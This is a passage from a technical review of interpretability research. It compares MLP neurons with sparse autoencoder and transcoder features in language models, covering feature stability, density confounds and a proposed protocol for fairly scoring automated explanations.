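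The two signs cover the neuron's positive and negative sides. The threshold $\tau$ is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. In most of the 13 public Gemma, Qwen and Llama transcoders examined, these features form a visibly separate cluster.

The table gives results for six of them. The middle columns are for one layer, two thirds of the way through the model, with $\tau = 0.6$. The last two columns average over the second half of the layers, with $\tau = 0.7$.

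| Model | Share of dictionary, one layer | Share of activations, one layer | Share of dictionary, second half | Share of activations, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 3.6% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 7.2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 17.7% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 3.8% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 9.4% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32,000 features | 39.4% | 64.9% | 31.1% | 34% |

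Neuron-aligned features thus account for over half of the activations in many late layers, and in seven of the 13 transcoders by the stricter measure. They make up a small share of the dictionary partly because it has far more features than the layer has neurons. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer, so even one feature for each side of every neuron would fill only 8% of a dictionary with 262,144 features.

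These features fire when their matching neurons are highly active. The team used each neuron's activation to predict whether its matching feature fires, and the median AUC was at least 0.977. Unlike correlation, AUC does not fall when the feature has a higher threshold. The thresholded copy in the first example would have an AUC of 1, even where the correlation is 0.07.

Transcoder features in late layers are therefore often just slightly cleaned-up neurons. This is less true of SAE features. In an SAE trained on the MLP output of Gemma 3 4B, neuron-aligned features made up 4.4% of the dictionary and 19% of activations, even with a looser threshold of 0.5.

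### Word pairs that no neuron represents

Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked for specific concepts that neurons might lack. They chose 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each pair, they collected 1,600 passages that contain it and 1,600 that contain only one of its words, split evenly between the two words. They trained probes (simple classifiers) to detect the pair from one or more units in the first six layers of the model.

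For each pair, they took the best single unit and checked whether the text that activates it most strongly contains that pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the dictionary features and 0.0% of the neurons. Yet the neuron probes reached a mean AUC of 0.988 out of 1.

Both results can be true because the probe only has to separate the pair from its near misses. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on "social security", 1 on the near misses and up to 10 on text about chess. Its AUC is 1, but its strongest activations are all on text about chess. The rarest pairs in the test occur about three times per million tokens. If the neuron's activation exceeds 2 on 1% of ordinary tokens, then for every three occurrences of a pair that rare, it fires more strongly on about 10,000 other tokens than on the pair.

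A probe can also detect a word pair by combining neurons that don't individually represent it. One neuron might fire when the previous word is "social" and also in recipes, and another when the current word is "security" and also in song lyrics. Their sum is higher on "social security" than when only one of the two words is in place. Probes with eight neurons averaged between 0.982 and 0.991, depending on the layer, while probes with a single neuron averaged between 0.854 and 0.891. The figure of 0.988 therefore seems to describe groups of neurons.

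The same caution applies to probes for other concepts. On 113 tasks covering concepts such as sentiment and topic, single neurons in Gemma 3 4B beat single dictionary features on 70 tasks and lost on 18, but this doesn't mean that 70 neurons represent those concepts.

The third claim holds for word pairs in this model, because the layer carries the information and many features are specific to a pair, but almost no neuron is. The result depends heavily on how the dictionary was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, one type of transcoder matched 21.7% of the pairs and a plain TopK transcoder only 2.6%, with similar AUCs. The number of available neurons also matters. Gemma 4 26B divides most of each MLP layer into 128 blocks and uses eight of them for each token. The 128 blocks hold about 90,000 neurons per layer, and the best of these neurons matched 20.1% of the pairs.

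### Evidence for concepts spread over several neurons

On the more favourable reading, unmatched features are concepts that the model represents with groups of neurons. The four features that Bricken and colleagues studied in detail support this reading. A dictionary for a second model, trained from a different random start, contained close counterparts of all four, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.92. Two models could share features just because they were trained on the same text. But removing the Arabic feature also lowered the probability that the model gave to Arabic tokens, as expected. The dictionary's training used no information about such effects, so they must come from the model.

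Shabalin and Piotrowski describe a visible example of neurons combining. When Gemma 3 4B is asked to translate the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons in layer 22. One responds to "red" and "transparent", one to colours in general, and one to similar-looking word pieces such as "ted" and "red". A TopK transcoder has two features whose strongest activations are all on "red", and neither is neuron-aligned. A mixture of four neurons reproduces the output direction of one of these features with a similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the closest single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this weak evidence. In the public Gemma transcoder, the only related features in the traced circuit are copies of the three neurons.

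Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, built features out of neuron groups directly. They collected a layer's neuron activations on many tokens in a matrix $A$ and approximated it as

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0 .$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature made of a limited set of neurons, and $Y$ records how strongly each feature contributes on each token. In a test with model-written sentences, like the one Gur-Arieh and colleagues used, more than three quarters of the features responded more to sentences that fit their description than to neutral ones, a share comparable to that of public SAEs. These features also steered generated text towards the described concept better than SAE features did.

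They found that features for different weekdays share a core of neurons and differ in a few others, which shows how a concept could exist in a layer without a neuron of its own. The comparison with SAEs is less clear, because the method produced only 100 to 400 features per layer, and such a small set may favour broad concepts that are easier to describe and steer towards.

### Evidence for structure that the dictionary adds

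If unmatched features were part of the model, one would expect a second training run to find them again. For TopK transcoders, the counts of recurring features that Shabalin and Piotrowski report imply these rates:

| Features in the transcoder | Neuron-aligned features that recur | Other features that recur |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | 9% |
| 256,000 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 91% | 1% |

SAEs show similar instability. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, had only 30% of their features in common. Some of the unshared features in their smaller SAEs had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and scored 0.87 on detection, but had no counterpart in the other run. A dictionary can evidently miss a real concept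 by chance.

Chance omissions from a fixed list of real concepts can't explain the whole pattern. If each run picked concepts from that list at random, larger dictionaries would overlap more. But the share of transcoder features that recur across runs falls from 30% to 2% as the dictionaries grow from 32,000 features to a million. Larger dictionaries may divide the same concepts more finely, and differently in each run.

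The training method also matters. A transcoder with 262,000 features that used JumpReLU instead of TopK had 67,000 recurring features. At most 13,000 of these were neuron-aligned, so at least 54,000 recurred without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge this group but do not explain it. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK ones.

Some features change little in training, which is another sign that they are arbitrary. In a TopK transcoder, the encoder directions of features that match no neuron kept a median similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, compared with close to zero for neuron-aligned features. But alignment can also result from the starting point. Starting the encoder at neuron directions raised the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the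 same training loss faster. Good reconstruction evidently leaves many encoder directions undetermined, so comparing weights isn't enough to determine which features are real.

A more direct test compares the transcoder's computation with the layer's. The layer's Jacobian at a given token is a matrix of how much each output number changes when an input number changes slightly. The transcoder also has a Jacobian, and each active feature contributes the term $d\,e^{\top}$ to it. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two matrices was about 0.3. The terms from the neuron-aligned features alone also had a similarity of about 0.3 to the layer's Jacobian, while the terms from all the other features together had a similarity of only about 0.05.

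This test doesn't penalise a feature just for combining neurons. If a feature mixes $n$ equally active neurons with perpendicular directions, its term overlaps with each neuron's term by $1/n$. The $n$ overlaps add up to 1, the same as for a copy of a single neuron. The low figure is therefore evidence against most unmatched features in this transcoder, at least as descriptions of how the layer responds to small changes. It is weaker evidence about whether they detect real concepts in the layer's input.

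Removing features gives a less clear result. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the output. Of these, 63 closely match a neuron's output direction and 24 match less well. Removing the 24 did not noticeably affect the model's accuracy at addition, so the researchers regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing the 63 lowered accuracy only from 94.3% to 75.2%, while removing all 87 lowered it to 30.6%. The 24 therefore seem to matter once the 63 are gone, perhaps because they duplicate some of what the 63 do.

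## What would a fair comparison look like?

Researchers disagree about whether a fair comparison should hold sparsity equal. On one view, sparsity is how a dictionary makes its units interpretable, because training it to use only a few features on each token pushes each feature towards a single meaning. Making neurons equally sparse before the comparison would then hide part of the dictionary's benefit. On the other view, anyone can make neurons sparse by ignoring their weaker activations, so the comparison should measure only what the dictionary's learned directions add at equal density. Shabalin and Piotrowski follow the second view in practice, advising anyone who compares a dictionary with neurons to keep roughly the 64 largest neuron activations on each token.

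### Should researchers control for sparsity?

The two views answer different questions. A confounder is an outside factor that differs between two groups and also affects the outcome, such as the layer the units come from. A mediator is a factor through which a cause has its effect. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, a trial that compared only patients with equal blood pressure would find no benefit. That result would mislead someone deciding whether to take the drug, but a pharmacologist could correctly conclude from it that the drug has no other effect on strokes.

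Dictionary training makes units activate rarely, so density is a mediator. A comparison should control for density if the question is whether learned directions are better than neuron axes, but not if the goal is to choose between a dictionary and a model's ordinary neurons.

Density also distorts the scores. For a rare unit, a judge that never picks a context gets 71% of the answers right. In the drug trial, the equivalent would be doctors overlooking strokes in patients with low blood pressure. This distortion needs correcting whichever question one asks. A better score corrects it and keeps any real benefit of sparsity, whereas matching densities removes both.

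Even with a perfect score, the share of the dictionary's lead that comes from sparsity may not be a single number. Here are some invented scores:

| | Fires often | Fires rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron directions | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Learned directions | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Ordinary features score 0.35 higher than ordinary neurons. If we make the neurons sparse first, sparsity accounts for 0.15 of this gap and the learned directions for 0.20. If we switch to learned directions first, sparsity accounts for 0.30 and the directions for only 0.05. A study of dense neurons, sparse neurons and sparse features allows only the first calculation, because it doesn't test learned directions without sparsity.

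Making neurons sparse also makes them worse at reproducing a layer's output. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the strongest neurons alone did worse than a constant guess. They then trained one matrix per layer to correct the output. With this correction, replacing the MLP layers with sparse neurons changed the model's predictions less than using transcoders did, although their reconstruction error was still higher. They trained the matrix partly to preserve the predictions, which gives the neurons an advantage over any transcoder trained only to match the layer's output.

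### Sparsity during training

Some of the best evidence for the first view comes from language models that are sparse from the start. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 small models on children's stories written by GPT-4. Their main model keeps eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer active on each token, a density of 0.1%. For each of 100 neurons per model, GPT-4o mini wrote a description from the contexts that activated the neuron most strongly. It then used the description to classify ten contexts where the neuron was active and ten where it was silent.

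| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, predicts text as well as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, as wide as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

At equal width, the sparse model leads by 0.20, give or take about 0.07. When Paulo and colleagues instead made the neurons of an already trained model eight times sparser, detection rose by only 0.02 in Gemma and not at all in Llama.

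The 0.20 gain in score can't be attributed to rare firing alone, because a model trained under the limit also learns different directions. Some of the gain may also be a scoring effect, since contexts where a unit is silent are easier to reject when it rarely fires. A useful control would be to take the wide dense model, keep only its eight strongest neurons on each token, and score those. If they scored 0.70, most of the gain would have come from training under the limit. The paper doesn't report this control, and all 35 models share one random seed.

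### Equal density, unequal scores

An experiment on GPT-2 Small shows how much scores can differ between dictionaries with the same average density. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three dictionaries of 16,896 features each on the same layer of the model's residual stream. The dictionaries differed in how their feature activations were computed. One was an ordinary SAE, one had an extra hidden layer in its encoder (an MLP encoder), and one used sparse coding, which has no encoder and searches for the best activations separately for each input.

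GPT-4o explained 500 features from each dictionary and then judged new examples. The densities below are L0 divided by the number of features that ever fire.

| Method | L0 | Dead features | Mean density of live features | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 35.7 | 11% | 0.24% | About 0.6 |
| MLP encoder | 31.1 | 22% | 0.24% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 18.6 | None | 0.11% | About 0.6 |

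The MLP encoder's features scored far higher than the SAE's at the same mean density, while the sparsest dictionary did no better than the SAE. Average sparsity therefore can't explain the MLP encoder's lead.

The scores need some caution, and O'Neill and colleagues did not score any neurons for comparison. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive examples, always answering "active" gives an F1 of 0.67 without any explanation, and the typical SAE explanation scored lower. A more powerful encoder might also compute concepts that the language model doesn't use. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this concern but consider it too restrictive, given how much computation goes into a transformer's activations.

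### A protocol

A fair study could answer both questions by running the comparison twice, once with ordinary neurons and once with neurons made as sparse as the features. The first run needs all of these steps except the third, and the second needs all of them.

1. Use one site and one layer. Score the MLP layer's hidden activations against an SAE trained on those activations, or against a transcoder for the same layer. This removes any advantage that comes from the location. Arora and colleagues argue that every new dictionary method should include an MLP neuron baseline.
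2. Split gated neurons by sign, and explain and score each side separately. Otherwise, a neuron with two clear but opposite meanings gets a low score.
3. Match densities pair by pair. For each feature, draw a neuron at random and raise its threshold until both fire on the same share of tokens. This removes the effects of rarity on the score, and also gives both units the same number of activations to sample from.
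4. Draw all contexts from one pool, with the same corpus and length for every unit and at most one context per document. This removes differences in the text and stops a judge from recognising a document instead of a concept.
5. Sample by decile, both for the explanation and for the test, and report the score for each decile. This removes the advantage that mixed units get when only their strongest activations count.
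6. Include similar inactive contexts. Choose them for both groups by the same rule, such as text that contains the unit's usual token in another setting. This removes the credit that vague explanations get for rejecting unrelated text.
7. Estimate each explanation's precision at the unit's real frequency. This exposes explanations that look accurate only because the test contains so many active contexts.
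8. Put bounds on the average for units that fire too rarely to score. This removes the advantage of leaving out a dictionary's worst features.
9. Score random controls for both groups, such as the partly frozen dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues and the neurons of a random network, at the same densities. This shows how much of each group's score needs no learned structure.

Selecting the top-k neurons is not enough for the third step. In the Gemma 3 4B layer that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, neurons at $k = 64$ fire on average about 12 times as often as the features of the sparser public transcoder. Matching the averages would require a $k$ of five or six, and individual neurons could still fire far more or less often than the features they are paired with.

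For the eighth step, giving every unscored feature 0.5 puts the lower bound for the large Gemma SAE at 0.67, and giving each a perfect score puts the upper bound at 0.82. The width of this range is half the share of features left unscored, so bringing it below 0.03 requires scoring more than 94% of the features. Scoring a feature that fires once in a million tokens with the 140 contexts that Paulo and colleagues use would take about 140 million tokens of text.

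### What precision would cost

The usual 100 inactive contexts are too few for the seventh step. If an explanation raises no false alarms on 100 random contexts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. For a unit active in 0.1% of contexts, that rate would mean a precision of

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.03} \approx 3\%,$$

even if the explanation covered every active context. Establishing a precision of at least 50% takes about 3,000 random contexts without a false alarm.

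Testing each unit on 3,000 contexts is affordable. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of detection with Llama 3.1 70B at $588 for 100,000 features, with 100 contexts each. At that price, the test would cost about 18 cents per unit, or less than $200 for 1,000 units.

The scorer's mistakes are harder to deal with. If it wrongly accepts 1% of plainly unrelated contexts, even a perfect explanation of this unit gets a precision of only 9%. Asking the scorer to check each accepted context a second time would raise this to about 91%, if its mistakes were independent and it never rejected a true match. Since the same error rate lowers precision most for rare units, researchers should compare precision only between units of equal density.

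### Scoring without explanations

Some tests leave out explanations, because an explanation can be poor even when the unit is clear. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used intruder detection. A judge sees four contexts that activate a feature and one that does not, and has to pick out the intruder. The four activating contexts all come from the same decile of the feature's activations. Random guessing is right 20% of the time, whatever the feature's density.

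They tested 56 features from SAEs trained on the MLP outputs of a small language model, SmolLM2 135M, and did the human judging themselves. Human accuracy averaged 65% overall and 78% on the strongest activations. It was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same 56 features correlated at 0.84 with the human scores (95% interval roughly 0.74 to 0.90). On a smaller set, two human judges agreed at 0.87. The usual tests matched the human scores less closely, at 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection (both measured by F1). Language models can therefore replace human judges on this task, at least for SAE features. Nobody has checked whether this also holds for neurons.

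Intruder detection also penalises mixed units more than the sort eval that Shabalin and Piotrowski used. Suppose a unit responds equally to several unrelated topics, the intruder shares none of them, and the judge recognises every shared topic. The judge picks the intruder if it is the only context whose topic no other context shares, but has to guess if some of the unit's own contexts also have unshared topics.

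| Topics per unit | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 46% |

The four-topic unit would score 97% on the sort eval with its ten examples, but a set of four often includes several odd ones out.

A judge can still succeed at intruder detection by recognising which tokens are marked, without grasping the concept the contexts share. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the test to a model that predicts the structure of proteins. The contexts were stretches of a protein, and the marked items were amino acids. Across 5,640 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the intruder 34% of the time, while a simple rule based only on which amino acids were marked scored 36%. When the intruder's most common marked amino acid was the same as in the other contexts, Claude's accuracy fell to 15%, no better than guessing.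 The equivalent in language would be a judge that recognises the word "match" but can't tell a sports match from a match that lights a candle, which is why the sixth step asks for similar inactive contexts.

The positions of the marks can also reveal the intruder. Jedryszek and Crook calculated that if they had placed the intruder's marks at random, a rule based only on the marks' positions would have identified the intruder 80% of the time. Copying a real pattern of marks from another of the feature's contexts reduced this to 20%. Paulo and Belrose placed the intruder's marks at random. The cue was probably weaker in their test because active tokens could be anywhere in the context, but scattered marks would still stand out for a unit that fires on runs of consecutive tokens.

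A judge also needs a test on units with known meanings. On 20 features that track a single amino acid, Claude at first scored 17%, because the team had limited its answers to 16 tokens. With 512 tokens, it scored 97%. For language, the sparse model that Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina built could be used for this test. They trained a transcoder on one of its layers with as many features as the layer has neurons and the same number active per token, so average densities are nearly equal by design. The transcoder's output directions only approximate those of the neurons, with an average similarity of 0.71. A scoring method that rated the transcoder's features clearly above these neurons would be suspect.

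### When frequency matching misleads

The protein study also shows how density matching can go wrong. Jedryszek and Crook asked whether features that recur across training runs are more interpretable than those that do not. They first compared the most and least stable features at matched activation frequencies and found no difference. The matching had put both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no feature was clearly interpretable, so there was little difference to find.

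They then sampled rarer features. Nine of 17 stable features (53%) passed the intruder test, compared with eight of 124 unstable ones (6%). This isn't a clean confirmation, because they chose the rarer band after seeing the first result and knowing where stability seemed to matter.

The same could happen with neurons and dictionary features. If researchers left both kinds of unit unchanged and matched only those with equal densities, they would pair neurons that fire unusually rarely with features that fire unusually often. Neither would be typical of its group, so a tie between them would be weak evidence about the rest. Raising the neurons' thresholds avoids this because it lowers their densities to match those of the features, which stay the same. Even then, the study should fix several density bands in advance and report each one separately, along with the share of units in each band.

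### How many units to score

To detect a true difference $\delta$ between two averages with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

units per group, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. In the large SAE that Paulo and colleagues tested, the middle half of the detection scores ran from 0.63 to 0.85. For a bell curve this range is 1.35 standard deviations wide, so $\sigma$ is about 0.16. Detecting a difference of 0.03 then takes about 460 units per group. A difference of 0.01, the SAE's lead over top-10 neurons in Ye and colleagues' results, would take about 4,200 at this spread. With only 100 units per group, the smallest difference a study could reliably detect is about 0.065.

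Neuron scores may vary less. For the top 32 neurons in Gemma, the middle half of the scores ran from 0.53 to 0.64, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.08. If neuron scores in the new study had the same spread, 290 units per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.03.

Scoring extra units helps more than testing each unit on more contexts. With 200 contexts, the sampling error of a single detection score is about 0.03, which is small compared with the differences between units. The units should come from several training runs and layers, because a large sample from one dictionary doesn't show how much the result would change with another run.

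### Which steps have published comparisons met?

The table covers the automated tests that compared features with MLP neurons. It leaves out the appendix test by Cunningham and colleagues, who used a single layer for both kinds of unit but gave few other details.

| Step | Bricken and colleagues | Templeton and colleagues | Paulo and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Shabalin and Piotrowski |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
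| Same site and layer | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes, for transcoders | Yes |
| Neurons split by sign | Not needed | Not stated | Not stated | No | Yes |
| Equal density | No | No | Roughly, on average, in Gemma | No, neurons rarer | No, neurons more common |
| One pool of contexts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whole activation range | Mostly strong bands | Mostly strong bands | Yes | No | Yes |
| Similar inactive contexts | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
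| Precision at real frequencies | Partly, by reweighting | No | No | No | No |
| Bounds for unscored units | No | No | No | No | No |
| Random controls | Dictionary only | No | Dictionary only | Neurons only | No |
| At least 460 units per group | Not stated | No | Not stated for neurons | Not stated | Not stated |

No study matched the density of individual units, and none ran random controls for both groups. The choice of site may have favoured the features in Templeton and colleagues' study, but the difference in density probably favoured the neurons in Ye and colleagues' study.

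In Shabalin and Piotrowski's sort eval, the neurons fired much more often than the features, so the neurons' "whole range" included many activations that a neuron as sparse as the features would not have. The researchers could test how much this matters by raising each neuron's threshold until it fires as often as a feature, then rerunning the sort eval on the activations they have already collected.
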